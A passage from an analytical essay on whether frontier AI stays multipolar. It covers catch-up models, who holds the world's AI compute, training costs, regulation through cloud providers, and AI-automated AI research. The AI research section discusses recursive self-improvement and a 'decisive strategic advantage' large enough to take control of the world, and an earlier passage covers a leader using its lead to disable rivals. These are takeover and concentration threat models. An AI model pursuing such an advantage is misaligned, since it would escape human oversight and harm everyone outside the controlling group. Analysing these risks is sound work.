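where *g*ₕ, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods (algorithms) and spending. With the paper's values, ln 14 is 2.64 and ln 3.92 is 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.658. The bottom line is 0.155 × 1.27, or 0.197, so the peak comes after 0.658/0.197, or about 3.3 years. An older estimate of *α*, 0.057, moves it to about 9 years.

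The paper gives 1,070 for *A*, and $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which is enough to work out the size of the advantage.

| Years after the start | Leader's yearly spending | Follower's yearly spending | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about $113 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

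By year 20 the leader would be spending roughly the whole world's annual output on one model, so its spending must stop growing this fast long before then. Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown in spending after five years changes the result very little.

Under these equations, however, the follower's lag in time keeps growing even while the gap in loss shrinks towards zero. The follower matches the leader's year-*t* model when its own compute has grown as much, which takes 1.93*t* years, so it matches the year-5 model in year 9.7 and the year-10 model in year 19.3. Real open-weight developers have stayed some months behind for several years, so they cannot be followers of this kind. They have increased their own spending, borrowed from the leaders, or both. A steady lag between Moonshot and OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that somebody with $1,000 can keep up.

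Somebody with $1,000 can do better by running a model that another company has trained than by training their own. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, and in their model a user on a fixed budget closes the gap much sooner than a developer does. Market data supports the claim about users. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the best models and those costing 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens has narrowed greatly. When they compare models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appears constant or even widening, so their argument is much more convincing about access to capable models than about the ability to train them.

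### Why the leader may stay ahead

The model assumes that better methods help the small developer as much as the large one. Four months later, all three researchers behind it co-wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which casts doubt on this assumption. The team examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small AI model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Even with other published improvements included, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

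Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Together they make up 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of K3, so the figure for large models is an extrapolation.

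To see how much this could matter, suppose in the earlier calculation that better methods multiply the follower's efficiency by only 1.5 each year (an invented figure) and the leader's by 2.8. The leader's advantage then peaks after 4.3 years instead of 3.3, at 0.37 instead of 0.20. After ten years it is still 0.25, almost three times the original figure. The follower catches up eventually, but one company or a few hold a large advantage for longer.

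In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use data on 809 models to separate the effect of training compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effects of shared progress, each company's own techniques and the individual model. At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model at the end of their data, in early 2025, was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start.

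Technique matters far more away from the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, some models were about 40 times as compute-efficient as others. Any fixed level of ability therefore soon takes much less compute to reach, while staying at the frontier still takes a lot. The frontier result rests mainly on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the data ends before K3 and most of the present generation. But the result is consistent with Moonshot having had to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model to get close to the frontier.

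Reinforcement learning is another difficulty for the *Meek Models* argument. The argument's formula describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, which can teach it only a limited amount. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and a developer can always set harder tasks. A leader with more compute can give its model more practice, including on problems no follower has thought of. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their results apply to reinforcement learning. The history described by Cloutier and colleagues suggests that a new training method can create a new lead, as happened with o1, so the leader's advantage might peak and shrink repeatedly without ever disappearing.

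A small difference in loss can also lead to a large difference in results. If one model completes each step of a job correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, the first will finish a 50-step job without a mistake 61 per cent of the time and the second only 8 per cent. This matters most in contests, where the better side wins everything and can steer the other into situations it has not met before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare this to a running race, where a tiny difference in speed decides the winner. They add that diminishing returns may come back once both sides play almost perfectly, but real conflicts are rarely as simple as board games.

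There is more evidence about hacking than about any other contest. An attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, even if better ones exist. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. The four-to-seven-month lead that UK AISI measured gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare.

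A leader could also use those months to try to disable its rivals. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader with that lead would win if it could prepare its attack in less than four months, even if the follower needed no time to build its defence.

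## Who uses the world's AI compute, and for what

If compute explains most of the performance of the best models, as Mertens and colleagues found, whoever controls the most chips has the best chance of staying at the frontier. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each of five US companies uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns them. Use and ownership differ a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only some of them.

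### How Epoch counts the chips

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips that capacity could run, based on the power each type of chip needs. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A second estimate, based on the rental price of a chip and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI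 reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, is 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, and Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower number. On the other hand, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how each company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

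The world total is uncertain too, because it depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
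|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

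In May, Epoch concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. On the September figures in the table, that is clearly true with a three-month delay, but about equally likely to be true or false with a six-month delay. Either way, no developer had much more than a fifth of the total, even at the top of its range. Epoch names only likely candidates for the rest, including smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, image and video generators, and the systems that decide what appears in an Instagram feed.

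### Who owns them

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

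### Why the leaders' share may rise

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch's illustration starts with two leading companies that hold 20 per cent between them and keep growing at OpenAI's rate. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^*t*,

which reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent in about five.

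More recent figures suggest that the leaders are still outgrowing everyone else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, while the computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 2.5-fold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September, more than it had paid for cloud computing in all of 2025.

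The leaders' compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for very long, because once they use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Companies were already on course to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Sustaining the leaders' fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double every year. Their share may therefore rise steeply for a few years before their growth slows. If two companies each had 40 per cent, the arrangement would still be multipolar, but there would be little room for a third.

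### Experiments, final training runs and inference

AI developers use compute for inference and for research and development. Research and development includes the final training runs, which produce the models customers use. It also includes the work before those runs: small trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

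| Developer | Final training runs, as a share of research compute spending | Other research spending per dollar of final training | Inference, as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% (2024) | $9.40 | about half (2025) |
| Anthropic | not known | not known | 40% (2025) |
| MiniMax | 22.6% (late 2024 to late 2025) | $3.40 | 21% (first nine months of 2025) |
| Z.ai | 12.3% (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $7.10 | 5% (first half of 2025) |

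The inference shares for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies come from spending figures that Epoch AI collected, and the figures for Anthropic are second-hand. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they used about 5 per cent of the company's total compute, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs. A rival that already knew which runs to do could have trained the same models for a tenth of the total. No follower knows that much, but Denain and Wu argue that published papers, rumours and distillation should let followers skip many of the leaders' experiments.

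If followers can save compute by imitating leading models, they should be spending a larger share of their research compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of taking more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, a larger number than it attributes to DeepSeek or Moonshot. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video model, Hailuo. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. Still, saving compute through imitation would help explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier when China has about a seventh of America's compute.

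When a chip runs AI agents, its memory and the software that schedules its work can matter more than its raw speed. According to Artificial Analysis, an agent reads long results from its tools, writes only a few hundred tokens, and sends much of the same text back at every turn. Epoch's index of inference performance takes memory and the links between chips into account. On this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 77 per cent more agent work than a year earlier, a gain that counts of H100-equivalents leave out.

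### What each configuration would need

To make a single system dominant, its developer would need, above all, more research compute than anyone else could assemble, because otherwise a follower would soon catch up. It would also need enough inference capacity to serve most of the world's customers. In 2025, OpenAI would have needed a fleet four to five times as large to hold half of the 16 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would not all have to be in one place, since only a large final training run gains much from having its chips close together. Many experiments are separate jobs that can run at different sites, and customers' queries can go to any data centre with a decent connection.

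With two tiers, small models can run on scattered, fairly modest machines, including the hospital's own, but the large model still needs a big research budget, a big final training run and clusters of fast chips to answer questions. It accounts for about half of the spending on difficult work, so its owner needs a large fleet of chips even with escalation. Epoch AI argued in May that demand for tokens was outrunning supply, and that a shortage would make frontier models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Scarce compute therefore favours two tiers, and when compute is plentiful it is easier to use the best model for everything.

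Many customers already choose models below the frontier. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how people used AI models on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones.

Wide distribution requires many owners of inference capacity and a source of new models. There is enough raw capacity. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, the five big developers left almost 10 million for others, enough for more than five companies the size of OpenAI. But many of those chips were already used for other work, and most belonged to the hyperscalers. To avoid relying on a few developers to release their weights, independent owners would have to pool their chips and train models together.

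### Training over long distances

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ideas that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one company trains a model across several data centres, and decentralised training, in which many independent contributors train a model together with nobody in charge.

Both can work in the same way. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites then combine their changes so that all the copies match again, and repeat the process. Traditionally, they have had to do this so often that the chips needed extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer, which can cut the traffic by a factor of 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 combined their copies once every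 38 minutes.

Large companies want to distribute training across several sites because electricity is hard to get in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that, if past trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, nearly five times the power capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The same companies still control the chips when training is distributed this way.

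Decentralised training would also spread control, but by mid-2025 it had produced only models of around 10 billion parameters, which scored lower than other models of the same size. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters. Methods that give every site a full copy of the model also exclude anyone whose machines cannot hold one, and few volunteers' machines could hold K3. Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar savings are possible when a model has to be split between sites. The field is also short of money. Its best-known start-ups had raised a total of about $145 million, roughly 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

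Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method the volunteers invent and run it on more chips. They think scattered machines are better suited to the later stages of training, which need less communication. Small owners may therefore do better to improve an existing open-weight model than to train one from scratch.

### Why costs favour a few suppliers

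Two years before Epoch's estimates, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out why the market might end up with very few developers. Training costs a great deal once, and each answer costs little. If a model costs *F* to develop and *v* per user to run, then with *N* users the average cost of serving one is

*F*/*N* + *v*.

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. That comes to $5 per user if spread over a billion users, about as many as OpenAI now has. A rival that spent as much but had 10 million users would have to recover $500 from each. A general model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries, while a specialist has only one.

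Rising costs also limit how many developers can survive. Suppose the frontier developers' combined revenue exceeds the cost of running their models by *R*, and each must spend *F* to stay at the frontier. Then at most *R*/*F* of them can break even. If *R* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, six can. If *F* then triples while *R* only doubles, four can. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether *R* or *F* would grow faster. *R* was probably growing very quickly in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. But the money is going mainly to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

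Data from users is a weaker advantage for the leading developers. A developer with more customers sees more examples of what its model gets wrong, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a lagging firm can gain more from new data than the leader does. A ChatGPT user also benefits little when somebody else joins, unlike the user of a social network. Habit probably protects the leaders more, because people tend to stay with the service they know.

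Korinek and Vipra were more worried about suppliers. They cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips make up just over 60 per cent of all AI compute, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply have won more customers. The warning is fair, but in this market Nvidia's main rivals are also among the largest owners of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

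A cloud company that also builds models could favour its own developers or deny chips to a competitor. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing rival models. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, which makes it much harder for any one supplier to cut off its compute.

### What keeps the market open

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their paper because competition grew so quickly. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4.

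Prices have continued to fall. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight, and most kept that position for only a few months. The OECD adds that agents use far more tokens per task, so a customer's bill may still rise.

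Customers switch models less than the turnover suggests. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their work to a single model. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet handled under 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Most firms seem to try several models and settle on one rather than divide their work among many.

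Low prices can also come before concentration. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platform markets began with numerous competitors losing money, until most failed and the one or few that survived raised prices. They add that AI developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. The fall in prices since then shows that the market is competitive now, but prices would also fall in a market heading towards concentration.

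Rented capacity is a better protection for newcomers, because they can compete without first building data centres. Anthropic has even agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceX, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. But companies that rent depend on the owners of the hardware. Hourly rental prices for graphics processors rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and a small developer has little hope of outbidding Anthropic.

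### Many models, few landlords

Even if a hospital uses models from a dozen developers, they could all run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, and more than 20 of them offered some of the open-weight models. Customers can therefore replace a host easily, but they would find it much harder to replace the few companies that make and own most of the chips.

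That dependence gives governments a way to intervene. Large data centres are easy to find, and a regulator could require a handful of cloud companies to check who their customers are, report very large training runs and stop a dangerous model on request. Open weights don't remove this option entirely because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips that few people can afford. Korinek and Vipra consider a rule for the developers of large models rather than the owners of the chips. It is borrowed from electricity supply and would require developers to offer similar customers the same terms.

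Rules that apply only to big training runs would miss a lot. A developer can split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole, and regulators could detect this only if the companies shared information. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues thought that work on customer checks was moving too slowly to prevent it. Most research spending goes to experiments, each of which may fall below a legal threshold even when together they cost nine times as much as the final run. Cloud companies also cannot oversee a small model that runs on a hospital's own computer.

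These powers would also belong mainly to the US government. About 72 per cent of recent AI compute is in the United States, so Washington could reach most of the world's large models through a few American companies. Other governments would have to rely on US cooperation, sign their own contracts with those companies, or build data centres at home.

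## AI that does AI research: whether a lead grows

A developer with more chips than its rivals can run more experiments, but until recently it still needed people to design and program them. If AI systems take over that work, a developer a few months ahead could use its best model to build the next one sooner, then use that model to build another sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

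AI that does AI research is the main reason to doubt that a multipolar world will last. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders, and the leading US companies seem closer still to one another. A lead of a few months is a modest advantage when progress is steady. But if each advance in AI speeds up the next, that lead might become what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world.

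### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In March the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with the Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

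Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Opus 4 sped it up about threefold, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times faster, but Mythos Preview is clearly much better at the task than Opus 4.

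Claude has also carried out a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the performance that weak supervision loses. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

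People still have better judgement about what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

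OpenAI has reported similar kinds of figures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. This compares the agents' running time with people's working hours, so it does not measure how much either achieved. According to Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the median OpenAI researcher uses over $600 worth of agents' work a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest users over $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown. Decisions about what to work on and when to stop made up only a small share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has built the "automated research intern" it promised for September, and aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

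### How much faster research has become

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure AI's overall effect on AI development at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

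METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. That drop could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, or that the measure is noisy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two.

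Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90 per cent, to April 2024, when models could contribute little to research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot check whether the latest acceleration has a different cause, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

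Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates how much AI increases each researcher's output, starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not sped up the other half, their output under a standard economic formula is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times what it was. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps more with unimportant code. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research as a whole 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

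Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from METR's result to its cause. Better methods are only one source of progress, and training compute is not growing any faster, so for the overall pace to double, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, four- to ninefold. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the present increase in labour at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

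Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding, which explains some of the gap between 2.5 and ten. But squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If methods were improving only 1.4 times as fast, the labour needed would be about double. The staff's figure is weak support, since developers in an earlier METR study believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 per cent. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic a good deal, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the effect is large or enormous.

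### Models that only their developers can use

The acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models fit a simpler explanation, in which progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

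Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview when the company polled them in March, and the public heard about it in April. Their head start was at least a matter of weeks. Outsiders know even less about the models behind OpenAI's mathematics results in October and the cryptography findings in December.

Published figures also understate how far followers trail, because they leave out unreleased models. A follower's true lag is the measured lag, plus the time the leader has held back its next model, minus the time the follower has held back its own. For example, if Moonshot appears five months behind, and the leader's next model has been ready for three months and Moonshot's for one (both invented figures), the true lag is seven months.

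A leader can hold back its newest model for research and still sell the previous one. This delays distillation, because followers can copy only the answers they can buy. Withholding every model would be expensive, since sales help pay for the chips that the next generation needs, and rivals would take the customers. The owner of a large model therefore has a reason to keep selling answers even if a model is most useful to it for building the next one. But a hospital that consults a large model about a rare disease may be getting the second-best model in existence, and the supplier decides how far that model is behind the best.

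### From a lag to a gap

Suppose that a follower traces the leader's path exactly, *L* years later. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *C*(*t*), the leader's advantage is the ratio

*C*(*t*)/*C*(*t* − *L*).

How this ratio changes over time depends on how capability grows. If capability grows exponentially, say sixfold a year, the ratio stays constant at 6^*L*, which is about 2.45 for a lag of half a year.

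If growth slows to a power law, such as *C* = *t*³, the ratio is (*t*/(*t* − *L*))³. It approaches one as *t* increases, because half a year becomes a smaller fraction of *t*.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. For example, *C* = 1/(*T* − *t*) rises towards infinity as the date *T* approaches. The ratio is then 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*), which also increases without limit. In the table, the lag *L* is half a year and *T* is four years.

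| Years since the start | Exponential growth | Power law | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 8.00 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 3.5 | 2.45 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 3.9 | 2.45 | 1.51 | 6.00 |

Growth can't actually reach infinity, so the last column can describe only a limited period before chips, electricity or something else runs short. That period might be all the time a leader needs. For most of the four years, the leader's advantage looks smaller than it would under exponential growth, so a small gap today is poor evidence that the gap will stay small.

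A constant ratio can also be very large. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the same leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

Earlier this year, the best open-weight models trailed the leaders on Epoch's index by four months, or 8 points, and the leaders were gaining about 2 points a month. If the leaders' pace doubled and the followers' pace doubled four months later, the gap would widen to 16 points and stay there. It would keep widening only if the leaders kept accelerating.

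All this assumes that the follower speeds up too. Suppose instead that the leader doubles its pace and the follower, four months behind, cannot speed up at all. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The follower is only where the leader was eight months earlier, so its lag has doubled. Followers can use AI for research by running open-weight models or renting the leaders' released ones, but they also need enough compute to do so. Few could give their best researchers $7,000 worth of agents' work a day.

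Faster progress makes specialised models harder to justify, even when the gap between companies stays the same, because customers have less time to recover the cost of building them. If general models overtook the tuned legal model in six months instead of a year, a law firm would need about 1,900 tasks a month to break even, twice as many. Fewer customers would then find a specialised model worth building.

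### Which kind of growth to expect

Economists describe research with a simple equation. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, and let *E* be research effort. The yearly growth rate of *S* is

*aES*^(−1/*r*),

where *a* is a constant. The last factor makes each improvement harder to find than the one before. The number *r* measures the returns to research: when the total effort spent so far doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

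Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(1 − 1/*r*). Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, slows to a power law if *r* is below 1, and is faster than exponential if *r* is above 1.

Small differences in *r* therefore matter a great deal. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.6 months, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years, though some physical limit would stop them first. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the possibility of such a "software intelligence explosion", judged in 2025 that *r* was probably a little above 1, but its range of estimates extended well below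 1.

The equation leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. With Greenblatt's weights and a fixed supply of compute, software progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At *r* = 1.2 it would slow down. If compute keeps growing exponentially, the same equation eventually gives steady exponential growth, and the leader's advantage stops growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

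Past progress looks roughly exponential. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and separates the effect of better software from that of more training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. But developers were hiring quickly and buying more chips throughout, so steady progress took rapidly growing effort. This would be expected if ideas were getting harder to find, and it does not show what will happen when AI supplies the effort.

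Catching up may take less compute than this figure implies. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At the lower figure, a follower six months behind would need a quarter of the leader's training compute, compared with about 40 per cent at Epoch's sixfold rate. One commenter objects that the estimate depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match these models with much less compute by using more efficient methods.

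Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. His account is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that training compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, though their data ended in early 2025.

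If Kaplan is right, a company's lead depends less on having the largest training run and more on knowing things its rivals do not. Such knowledge has usually spread within months, so a company with few chips can copy its rivals' discoveries. It would struggle to make new ones, because finding new methods takes experiments. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

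Anthropic expects much the same if research becomes fully automated, with the pace then depending on compute and how efficiently developers use it. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about one and a half times as many H100-equivalents as Anthropic, but one large contract could easily reverse that. Both had far more than the developers of open-weight models. Automated research could therefore leave the leading companies roughly level while everyone else falls behind, which would keep several companies at the frontier but make it easier for a very small group to act together.

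### Whether a lead would be decisive

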